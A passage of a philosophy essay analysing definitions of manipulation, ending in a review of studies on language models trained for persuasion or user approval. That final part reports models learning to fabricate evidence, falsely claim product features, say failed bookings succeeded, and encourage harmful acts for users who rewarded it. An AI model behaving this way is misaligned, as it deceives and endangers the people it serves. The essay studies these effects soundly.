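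Breakey's persuader, by contrast, isn't indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. She sincerely wants her listener to accept her conclusion for good reasons, and she leaves out certain facts because she thinks they would stop him from appreciating those reasons. Her silence might even count as revealing reasons, if a method does so whenever it makes people more likely to recognise and follow them. Yet her behaviour seemed manipulative, at least when the listener relied on her to be frank. If she is at fault, it is because she won't let the listener judge the reasons for himself.

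The indifference view does better with the sincere influencers who troubled Noggle. On this view, whether the racist manipulates his neighbours depends on how he tries to influence them. He isn't manipulating them if he sincerely tells them what he takes to be the evidence so that they can see the danger for themselves, though he is spreading a harmful falsehood, but he is if he picks the most lurid rumours because those frighten people most, even if his own fear is sincere. The same goes for Janice's father, who could have explained his worries once and stopped. A child who sulks because sulking works also acts manipulatively, even if she sincerely thinks she deserves more attention. Klenk counts this as an advantage because he thinks people can manipulate without meaning to, when they are so consumed by getting what they want that they don't try to persuade.

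### If a bad reason had worked better

We can't see directly why someone chose an argument, so it helps to ask what they would have done in other circumstances. Klenk imagines a typical manipulator thinking that he would have used the same method even if it hadn't revealed the target's reasons. This suggests testing whether an influencer would still have chosen the method if it couldn't reveal reasons.

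The test is easy to apply backwards. Klenk asks whether the designers of a meditation app would have chosen its push messages if the messages hadn't revealed reasons to be mindful. He writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is no, but by his own definition a yes should count against the designers.

A deeper problem is that the politician passes the test if her voters are clever enough. Suppose they can spot a bad argument immediately. If her speech hadn't revealed any reasons to them, it would have failed, and she would have given a different one. So she passes, because she would not have used the same method whether or not it revealed reasons. Yet she cares no more about showing voters their reasons than she would if they were gullible.

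Klenk discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which you can influence Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every method open to you reveals reasons, so you can't fail the test, but Klenk thinks it would be wrong to conclude that you can't manipulate Spock. He therefore adds that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons, and he counts influencers as manipulative if they fail either requirement. This doesn't seem to help, because a proof sent to Spock meets the new requirement too. Under the new requirement, a well-meaning teacher would also wrongly count as manipulative if her explanation were so muddled that it revealed nothing to anyone.

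A better test keeps the argument fixed and varies what would be effective. If a bad reason had been more likely to win the election, the cynical politician would have used it, even if her actual voters are too clever to be persuaded by one. A politician who wanted voters to understand why the environment matters would have stuck to the good reason, or at least been reluctant to give it up. The saleswoman also fails this test, since she would have hidden unfavourable studies.

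On the indifference view, someone can sincerely believe her conclusion and still be manipulative. Suppose a campaigner believes passionately that the environment needs protecting and will say whatever gets people to agree. She is using good arguments this week because they happen to work, but she would have used bad ones just as readily. On this view, she is as manipulative as the politician who doesn't care about the environment at all. This is surprising but not absurd, since most of us have met people who believe in their cause and whose arguments we have learned to distrust.

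Even the better test is only a guide. On Klenk's 2024 wording, what matters is why influencers chose the means they did, and what they would have done in other circumstances is only evidence of that, sometimes misleading evidence. Almost everyone would use a bad reason if enough depended on it. Suppose a mother explains to her son why he has to finish his antibiotics, choosing her words so that he will understand. If he had refused, she would have told him that the pills would make him run faster, but that doesn't make her actual explanation manipulative. Conversely, a politician might avoid bad arguments only because her party expels anyone caught using them. She would pass the test even though she has no interest in showing voters anything.

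### Bored teachers and hired lawyers

If indifference to revealing reasons is enough for manipulation, then manipulation may be much more common than people think. A bored teacher explains the seasons clearly and accurately, but he would have taught astrology for the same salary. A lawyer defends an innocent client by presenting a sound alibi to the jury. She took the case for the fee, would have represented the other side if they had called first, and picked her best witness because jurors like him. Few people would say that the teacher manipulates his students or that the lawyer manipulates the jury.

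Klenk's first condition implies that a bored teacher who only wants to get through the hour isn't manipulating his students, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything. But suppose he gets a bonus when they do well in the exam. He now wants them to believe the right things about the seasons, and only for the money.

Klenk gives an answer for people like this when he discusses advertising. Someone who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine need not care about the people who walk past it. To avoid manipulating them, he only has to care about his means, not about their ends. The teacher could use the same defence, since he doesn't care what becomes of his students but chose a clear explanation so that they would understand it.

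However, he wanted them to understand only because that is how students get good marks. If this is enough to show that he is not manipulating them, the politician with clever voters can say that she wanted them to see the reasons for protecting the environment because that was how to get their votes. Klenk would reject this defence, since he says that manipulators may reveal reasons when it suits them but never as a final end. Yet if revealing reasons has to be a final end, the man with the poster fails the requirement too, since his final end is presumably to sell medicine. It is hard to find a reading of the requirement on which she is manipulating people and he is not.

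We might separate the cases by asking whether the influencer's plan requires the target to understand. The teacher's plan does, if the exam is good, because students who merely felt convinced would fail it. The politician needs votes, and she doesn't care whether people vote for her because they understand or because they like her voice. This test would clear the teacher of manipulation but not the lawyer, who needs a verdict, and probably not the man with the poster.

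Klenk's other answer is to accept that many of these people act manipulatively but deny that this is a criticism. He admits that very many sellers are manipulators, since they don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons. So are lovers and the parents of young children. In his view, manipulation is wrong only where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. That is why parents owe their children more explanations as the children grow older. A trial lawyer may be manipulating jurors without doing anything objectionable, because they know she is there to win and the court has given her that job. Breakey's definition would not count her as a rational manipulator, because the jury expects a one-sided case.

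People normally use "manipulative" to criticise, which is a problem for the neutral definition. The Encyclopedia accepts that a neutral sense may suit some purposes, such as scientific studies of how organisms affect each other's behaviour. But it points out that anyone who adopts one still has to explain why wrongful manipulation is wrong. If the lawyer and Iago are both manipulators, we need to explain why Iago is so much worse. The obvious answer is that he leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and trickery accounts already define manipulation in those terms.

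Klenk is also willing to count some coercion as manipulation with force or the loss of agency added. In 2024 he still listed it as a key challenge to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. So he recognises the problem, at least for generative AI, and doesn't claim to have solved it.

### Reasons the persuader does not accept

A narrower rule would prohibit some cynical persuasion but allow the lawyer's. According to the Encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding, in work he has continued with Oprea, proposes ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy. Under these conditions, persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. The lawyer with the innocent client can meet the condition on reasons, since she accepts that the alibi is a reason to acquit. She would violate it if she defended a client with an argument she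 thought worthless.

For beliefs, the rule gives much the same results as Noggle's account. It classes the politician who thinks her own arguments are bad as manipulative, but not the one who finds them sound and doesn't care. It also covers lucky cases like Ana's, because she didn't accept that the shop was shut.

The part about emotions is stricter. The politician who baits his opponents with sexist remarks doesn't share their anger, so he breaks the rule even if he privately agrees that his remarks deserve it. On the influencer-relative version, he might not count as manipulative, since he would be provoking an emotion he considers appropriate. But a calm doctor who frightens a reckless patient about his blood pressure also seems to break the rule. She thinks he should be afraid, but she isn't afraid herself, and the risk is to his heart, not hers. A more plausible rule would require only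 that persuaders consider the emotion appropriate for the target, which is close to what Noggle says.

The ban on giving reasons that the speaker doesn't accept can also be too strict. Suppose an atheist wants a Christian friend to forgive her brother, and reminds her of what the Gospels say about forgiveness. The atheist doesn't accept the Gospels as a reason for anything, but if she is open about that, she doesn't seem to be manipulating her friend. She is helping her friend think through what the friend already believes. Dowding could accept this and keep his conditions, because he doesn't try to define manipulation directly. He offers the conditions as an ideal for democratic persuasion, and someone can fall short of that ideal without manipulating anybody.

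## Are these cases really manipulation?

A defender of the objective version who can find no fault in the target can still deny premise (3), that the influence was manipulation. So far, the main support for (3) has been that many people find it obvious when they hear the cases. But the defender can explain that reaction in several ways without accepting the premise.

### Trying and succeeding

Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, call it uncontroversial that deceivers have to affect what their targets believe. A deceiver must make a false belief begin, persist or grow stronger, or make a true one weaken, disappear or fail to form. Ana's lie had none of these effects on Ben's beliefs about the shop.

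The defender can say that Ana likewise failed to manipulate Ben, even though her plan worked. Someone can carry out a plan successfully and still be wrong about what they have done. Suppose a man walks out of a restaurant with an umbrella that he thinks belongs to another diner, and discovers at home that it is his own. He got the umbrella he wanted in the way he planned, and he showed that he is willing to steal, but he didn't steal anything.

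The comparison is imperfect, since Ben moved a wardrobe because of what Ana told him, while the other diner did nothing and lost nothing. But Ben would also have moved it if an honest friend had told him the same thing, so moving it can't by itself make him a victim of manipulation.

This reply treats "Ana acted manipulatively" and "Ben was manipulated" as separate claims, like "she lied" and "she deceived him". The two are easy to confuse. Gorin concludes that Green acted manipulatively in Global Warming, but he takes this case and Trust Me to show that people can act on good reasons and still have been manipulated into doing so. Many readers will agree with him about Green but think that her voters were simply persuaded.

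A defender could therefore offer the objective version only as an account of being manipulated and borrow an account of acting manipulatively. On Noggle's account, Ana acts manipulatively, but Ben isn't manipulated because his belief is true. On Klenk's, the indifferent politician also acts manipulatively, though she doesn't manipulate voters who follow her good arguments. This approach fits many of the intuitions, since they were mostly about Ana and the politician.

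On a purely objective account, the sincere racist's frightened neighbours have been manipulated, but on Noggle's account he didn't act manipulatively. Accepting both sounds like saying that someone was robbed but nobody robbed him. The defender can avoid this by requiring both a manipulative act and a faulty result. Klenk objects that a similar mixture, which combines norms for the target with norms for the influencer, is inelegant and wrongly implies that manipulators aim to break those norms. The defender needn't say that they aim to, but she does have to give up the idea that the influencer's mind is irrelevant to whether someone has been manipulated. She can still hold premise (1), which is only that a faulty state is necessary.

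### Can a true statement be a lie?

Philosophers have traditionally held that a statement can be both true and a lie if the speaker thinks it is false. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In their story, federal agents are looking for Mary and ask her friend Jacob where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is.

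In the first experiment, 83 people read this version. Some had to say whether Jacob lied, and others whether he told the truth. Across both groups, 78.3% said that he lied or didn't tell the truth. That seems to support the traditional view, but Turri and Turri suspected that the question was distorting the answers. People may have answered from Jacob's point of view, since he thought he was lying. Or they may have wanted to express disapproval, and the question gave them only one way to do it.

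The second experiment therefore offered more options. Of the 41 people who read about Jacob's true but dishonest statement, 88% said that he tried to tell a lie but failed, and only two people said that he succeeded. A critic could object that a failed lie might still be a lie, so a third experiment asked 80 people to choose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied". 90% said he actually did lie when the statement was false, compared with 10% when it was true.

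Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth*, reply that these results are compatible with the traditional view if we allow for how people interpret such questions in conversation. They report three experiments of their own that support that view. The wording could matter because, for example, someone might take a "successful" lie to be one that misleads its audience, and Jacob's statement didn't mislead anyone about where Mary was. This explains the second experiment better than the third, although some people may have read "only thinks he lied" as "only thinks he said something false".

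Turri and Turri's explanations for their first result also apply to manipulation. People who say that Ana manipulated Ben may be taking her point of view, or they may be criticising her in the only terms the question allows. But we can't tell from the experiments whether these people would change their answers if they had more options. Whether a lie can be true is also a separate question from whether Ben was manipulated. Even if a lie has to be false, manipulation might not require a false belief.

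I know of no experiment on manipulation into true beliefs. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) study manipulation, but only how it affects people's judgements of whether the manipulated person is responsible for what he does. Someone could easily run a version of the third experiment with Ben's story, asking whether Ana manipulated him or only thinks she did. Until then, claims about what most people would say about Ben are largely guesswork.

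### One step or the whole plan?

In Trust Me, the man spends two months winning the woman's trust so that he can lie to her. "He was manipulating her the whole time" can be true of his campaign as a whole even if some parts of it weren't manipulation. Similarly, a burglar may ring the doorbell to check that nobody is home as part of his plan to break in, but ringing the doorbell isn't itself breaking in.

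Gorin makes the stronger claim that the man manipulates the woman even when he gives her a sound argument. One way to test this is to ask what she should reconsider after finding his journal. She should stop trusting him. But suppose one of his arguments showed her that she was paying too much for her pension. If she understood the argument, she still has good reason to believe its conclusion. So he seems to have manipulated her into trusting him, but not into believing that she was overpaying.

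However, the same test counts against the defender in Ben's case. Once Ben learns that Ana made up her story, he should stop believing that the shop is shut, at least until he checks, because he had only her word for it. If a manipulated belief is one that the target should reconsider after learning how it came about, Ben's belief is manipulated even though it is true. The defender can answer that the test detects poor support, not manipulation. But then the test doesn't show that the woman's belief about her pension wasn't manipulated.

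In Global Warming, the later purpose is to enact emissions policies that most of Green's voters oppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes manipulating a person's mind from manipulating her situation. The political scientist William Riker called one kind of situational manipulation "heresthetic", which means structuring the world so you can win. His examples include gerrymandering (drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side) and "poison pill" amendments, which people add to a bill to make it fail. Green's platform is arguably similar, because it attaches unpopular policies to popular ones so that no one can vote for one set without the other. On this interpretation, she manipulates the voters' options rather than their opinions about the popular policies.

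Consider a version of the case without the emissions policies, in which Green has no strong views of her own. She studies the polls, adopts policies that are popular and correct, argues for them well, and carries them out once elected. Some people would find her unprincipled, but others would say she is doing what a representative should. It is much less natural to say she manipulated anyone.

In both of Gorin's cases, much of the intuition seems to come from the later purpose. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives an example without a planned lie or an unwelcome outcome. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D rather than A, and Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne first persuades her to choose B, then, once B seems normal, to move to C, and later to D. Gabby has good reasons at every step, and D is no worse for her than A. Cohen thinks Daphne manipulated Gabby without leading her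 astray.

But if Daphne's arguments for D were convincing by themselves, she could have given them at the start. She presumably took the longer route because she expected D to seem more natural to someone who was used to C, which isn't a reason to prefer D to A. A defender can say that Gabby's choice rests partly on habit, which is a fault in how she reached it. If we stipulate that habit played no part and the arguments alone persuaded Gabby, Daphne seems only to have presented her case in stages. She still kept her overall plan secret, though, and some people will think that is enough for manipulation.

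Cohen also gives a pair of cases in which David hopes that Dina will bring a friend to a party. In one, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says she would meet useful people there. In the other, he approaches her and says the same thing, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen thinks only the second is manipulation. This suggests that giving good advice for a hidden motive isn't always manipulative, which is what the defender says about many cynical cases. In the second case, Dina may mistake David's approach for a sign that he likes her, so the objective version could agree with Cohen about both cases.

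Another of Cohen's examples involves no selfish purpose. Michael correctly thinks Rachel should stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he has noticed that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He therefore explains his reasons in an unenthusiastic voice so that she won't suspect he has the same plan. Cohen says Michael is acting manipulatively.

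Perhaps Michael is manipulating Rachel, but many people would just call him tactful. Rachel accepts good advice for good reasons, and the fact he hides would only have distracted her. People could agree about everything Michael did and still disagree about whether it was manipulation, which suggests their disagreement is partly about what the word means.

### How sharp is the word "manipulation"?

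If Barnhill is right that people use "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes requiring the target's state to really be faulty and sometimes not, then Ben was manipulated in one ordinary sense but not in another, and thinking harder about his case won't show which sense is correct.

According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Felicia Ackerman makes a more general claim. She associates manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and interference with rational deliberation, but argues that none of these is either necessary or sufficient by itself. Cohen develops a similar view, on which manipulation is a cluster concept. Instances of a cluster concept resemble each other in various ways, and an instance is more typical the more of the relevant features it has. *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a later chapter of his book, lists ten criteria:

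- the kind of intention the influencer has
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- a situation in which people expect little influence

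Iago meets nearly all of these criteria. The man in Trust Me meets several, because he hides his purpose, makes the woman a pawn in his plan, and influences her in a setting where she probably expects ordinary friendliness. The indifferent politician acts in her own interest and may hide her motives, but she doesn't subvert her voters' reasoning, and people expect politicians to try to influence them. The saleswoman with the six studies is an even less typical case of manipulation, especially if the pharmacist has checked the public register himself. That would explain why people feel less sure about her than about Iago.

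But some cases without an obvious fault are fairly typical on this list. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and approaches the father there, because the contrast with the chocolates and the presence of the children will make it hard to refuse. The father gives him money. In doing so the father acts on his own values, since he often gives to charity and wants to teach his children to put needy people first. Yet the beggar has studied him, chosen his weakest moment and made him part of a plan. An objective theorist could say that embarrassment influenced the father too much, but if it only reminded him of what he cares about, there was no such fault.

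The cluster view explains why people hesitate about the counterexamples, but it also implies that the objective version is false as a definition, whatever we decide about Ben. If no single criterion is necessary for manipulation, a faulty state isn't necessary either. A defender of the objective version could keep only the weaker claim that manipulation typically leads people into faulty states.

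The view has its own problem, since it lists ten criteria but gives no way to weigh them. Cohen argues that we need some practical understanding of manipulation before we can apply any definition of it, and he thinks we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception. People may use the word that way, but they then have few reasons to offer each other when they perceive a case differently, while an objective theorist at least has something definite to look for.

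### Do we need to decide?

Even if the word "manipulation" is vague, we may be able to say what the influencers did wrong. The Encyclopedia reports Barnhill's recommendation that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we identify the feature that makes people suspect manipulation, then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, quotes her view that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the target, by influencing the target's practical reasoning other than by giving additional reasons.

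Gibert supports this with examples of manipulation that she thinks isn't wrong at all. In one, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing cautiously, so that the opponent takes foolish risks. The taunts make the opponent reason worse, but they seem to be a legitimate part of the game.

On Gibert's view, we could criticise Ana for lying without deciding whether she also manipulated Ben. The politician who gives good arguments would not be wrongfully manipulating voters, at least not those she influences only by giving them reasons. We could still criticise her for hypocrisy, or for breaking her promises if she does.

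Parmer replies that Gibert can't avoid the question of definition so easily. People might have a right not to be manipulated, and we can't tell whether they do without knowing what manipulation is and whether it always involves something objectionable. Parmer adds that people often complain about being manipulated. If this complaint is never correct as it stands, Gibert has to explain why it is so common. But in a particular case we may be more confident that someone has lied or broken a promise than we are about any definition of manipulation. So Parmer's reply does more damage to a general theory of when manipulation is wrong than to Gibert's way of judging Ana.

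The distinction between attempt and success also matters in one of Gibert's examples, which Parmer discusses. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have, so she can add a right whenever an example requires one.

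Now suppose that Sue has already lost interest in Tom, but Molly doesn't know this. Tom's conclusion is then true, so Molly hasn't misled him about Sue, although she tried to. If she still wronged him, Gibert needs to find another right that she infringed, perhaps a right that people not try to mislead him. Or Gibert could say that Molly's attempt reflects badly on her but didn't wrong Tom. This would be much like saying that Ana acted manipulatively but didn't manipulate Ben.

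## What happens when AI systems are trained for results rather than accuracy?

The saleswoman who would have hidden unfavourable studies and the politician who took her arguments from the polls are invented, but developers can now build AI systems that behave rather like them. They do this by training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to what its messages achieve. Whether such a system can manipulate anyone is a separate question, but researchers have measured what it learns to write.

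### Two audiences

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several messages for the same situation, and a person or a program scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write messages like those that scored well. The score can measure approval (a user clicks a thumbs-up), engagement (a user keeps chatting) or persuasion (a user's opinion moves). *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, proposes using the change in the listener's beliefs as the reward for each turn of a conversation. None of these scores depends directly on whether the message is true.

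Suppose a company trains a model to get people to have their boilers serviced. The messages it tries include a true one, that a neglected boiler can leak carbon monoxide, and a false one, that people can be fined for skipping a service. The true message persuades 30 people in 100 and the false one persuades 35, so the model learns to send the false one.

Now suppose the company trains the same model on people who look things up. Those warned about carbon monoxide find that the warning is correct, and 40 in 100 book a service. Those told about the fine find no trace of it, and only 25 in 100 book. This time the model learns to send the true message.

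The company hasn't changed the model or the reward. The second audience has a true belief and a good reason to book, but only because the truth happened to score better with them. They are much like the pharmacist whose saleswoman had no unfavourable studies to hide.

If the model can't tell who checks claims, the message it learns to send depends on how many people do. When a fraction *p* of the audience checks, the true message persuades 30 + 10*p* people in 100 and the false one persuades 35 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is a quarter. Below that, the model sends everyone the false message, including the people who check. If the model can tell who checks, it scores best by sending each group the message that persuades more of them. When the groups are the same size, sending everyone the truth persuades 35 people in 100, while sending the truth to those who check and the false message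 to the rest persuades 37.5.

In real training, a model can't learn to send a message it never tries, and developers often start with a model that earlier training has made reluctant to write falsehoods. So researchers need experiments to find out whether false messages work as well as true ones, and whether models trained on results learn to use false messages. They can test the first by instructing a model to persuade, but to test the second they have to train a model on results.

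### Do true messages work better?

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a language model can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked because the truth has better evidence on its side. They instructed models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated it again.

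The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so people's beliefs nearly always became less accurate when they rose and more accurate when they fell.

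Whether it was promoting a theory or debunking one, the model mostly supplied a large number of factual-sounding claims. The standard model made more false claims when promoting (22.8%) than when debunking (4.5%), but its persuasion didn't depend on them. Even in the quarter of its promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The model misled people through its selection of facts, as in the case of the pharmacist who saw six studies out of ten.

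In the third experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when debunking but raised it by only 4.6 when promoting, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the fourth, they allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when instructed to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

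The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting moved only 7% that far. A later correction also brought belief in the promoted theories below its starting level. But before the correction, people rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, so training a model on those ratings would reward it for promoting false theories.

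In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the two audiences. They instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with the model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

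The model persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, but also 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. On the fifth question, it persuaded students slightly more often when its answer was false (82%) than when it was true (76%), though the difference was not significant. Students answered that question correctly 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterward.

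In later experiments, when people saw the correct answers, a reliably helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a reliably unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. So people can become more like the audience that checks, but apparently only if someone shows them the correct answers. Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get such feedback on financial, dietary or career advice, where results come late and have many causes.

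The model had the same instructions whether its assigned answer was true or false. Flattery, which has no bearing on which answer is right, was the strategy most closely associated with success. It therefore helps to measure a model's methods separately from its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It counts manipulative cues in the model's messages and measures changes in what people believe or do.

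### More claims, fewer of them accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to change their minds. For some of these conversations, the researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

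This is very close to the boiler example. With two open-source Llama models, picking replies this way increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Prompting had a similar effect. The most persuasive of eight prompts was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. Yet with this prompt, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

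Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Persuasion seemed to depend on how many claims a model made, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

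So accuracy may have fallen simply because the score did not reward it. If true and false claims persuade equally well, training for persuasion favors neither. In the boiler example, by contrast, the false message wins because people find its falsehood convincing.

We can't say whether the participants' opinions ended up correct, because the study measured how much they agreed with political statements, not whether the statements were right. Someone may have moved towards a sensible policy after hearing several false claims about it. The models' instructions also didn't depend on which side was right.

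### Training for approval

The closest real counterpart to the two audiences comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two versions of a shopping assistant. Simulated shoppers wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products had it. The researchers trained one version on ratings the shoppers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after making their choice and learning how it turned out.

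The first version learned to claim features that the products didn't have. In one example, it recommended two televisions as 8K when neither was. The second version correctly replied that none of the options had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of training with 200 real people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew whether their product met the requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 for the first version and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether people would return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

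The first assistant left more people with false beliefs about what they were buying. Both assistants had learned to do whatever earned good ratings, and they differed mainly in how much their raters knew when rating them.

In a companion paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at the effects of training on immediate ratings. They varied whether the model's information showed that a product had a given feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. The table shows how often one model claimed that the product had the feature.

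| The model's information about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training also made the model more likely to claim the feature when the product really had it (first row), so a shopper who asks about such a product is now more likely to get a true answer. But the model makes the same claim in most of the other cases too. Because there were equal numbers of each kind of case, the share of these claims supported by the model's information fell from about 73% to 39%.

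Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. These beliefs stayed much more accurate than its reports, so the model had not simply become confused. They also calculated an index of indifference to truth, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. An honest speaker scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims reliably reverse his beliefs. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to his beliefs scores 1. Training raised the model's index by 0.285, so its claims moved towards what Frankfurt calls bullshit rather than towards consistent lying.

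An assistant can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rated encouraging replies highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice.

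Given the boiler example, we would expect this from a model that can tell its users apart. The same training for approval produced both the appropriate advice most users got and the dangerous encouragement a few got. Testing the model only on typical users would have revealed little wrong with it.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. That question needn't contain any falsehood, and the weather may well be a reason not to go, but the model had learned to ask it because this avoided a bad rating.

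All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that most real people wouldn't give such feedback in every setting. But real people tend to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies, which affirm whatever the user thinks, about 9% higher in quality than other replies. Training for approval therefore rewards such replies.

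Whether sycophancy misleads people depends on whether they were already right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models gave sycophantic replies in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. A model that always agrees with users will confirm their true beliefs in the same way as their false ones.

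But many experiments on flattery don't involve training for approval. One prompt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) instructs the model to agree with the user "even if you have doubts". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a model designed to affirm users' views with a neutral one. Such studies can show how flattery affects people, but not how often a model trained on their ratings would learn to flatter them.

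### Training to convict and to sell

In the studies of approval, a model could please users without changing their minds. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models almost entirely for changing beliefs. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trained model always played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting.

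With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised this probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. After training, it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. Training against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, led to fabrication in 73% of trials, compared with nearly all trials for the stubborn juror. So an audience that is hard to persuade doesn't necessarily keep a model honest. In the boiler example, false claims were unprofitable because people checked them, not because people were reluctant to book.

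Misrepresentation and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between them or depend on whether the defendant was guilty. Some defendants presumably were guilty, and in those trials a juror could reach the right verdict partly because of evidence the prosecutor had made up.

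Some of the fabrications were not lies, because the models did not recognise them as false. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, and found that they got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. But teaching the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced their use of dishonest strategies. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training.

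Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues penalized each dishonest or coercive strategy, the models used fewer than half as many but were less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. In the boiler example, taking more than five points off the false message would give the true one the higher score, even with people who never check anything.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After training, the models produced more deceptive or harmful content in most comparisons, but the percentage increases can exaggerate the change. The largest, a 188.6% increase in disinformation in one model's social media posts, was a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

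After training, the other model's audience preferred its social media posts more often, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. El and Zou had trained both models the same way and rewarded neither for accuracy. They didn't measure what the audiences came to believe, but readers of the second model's posts would have seen fewer falsehoods as a side effect of training for popularity.

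### Saying goodbye to a companion app

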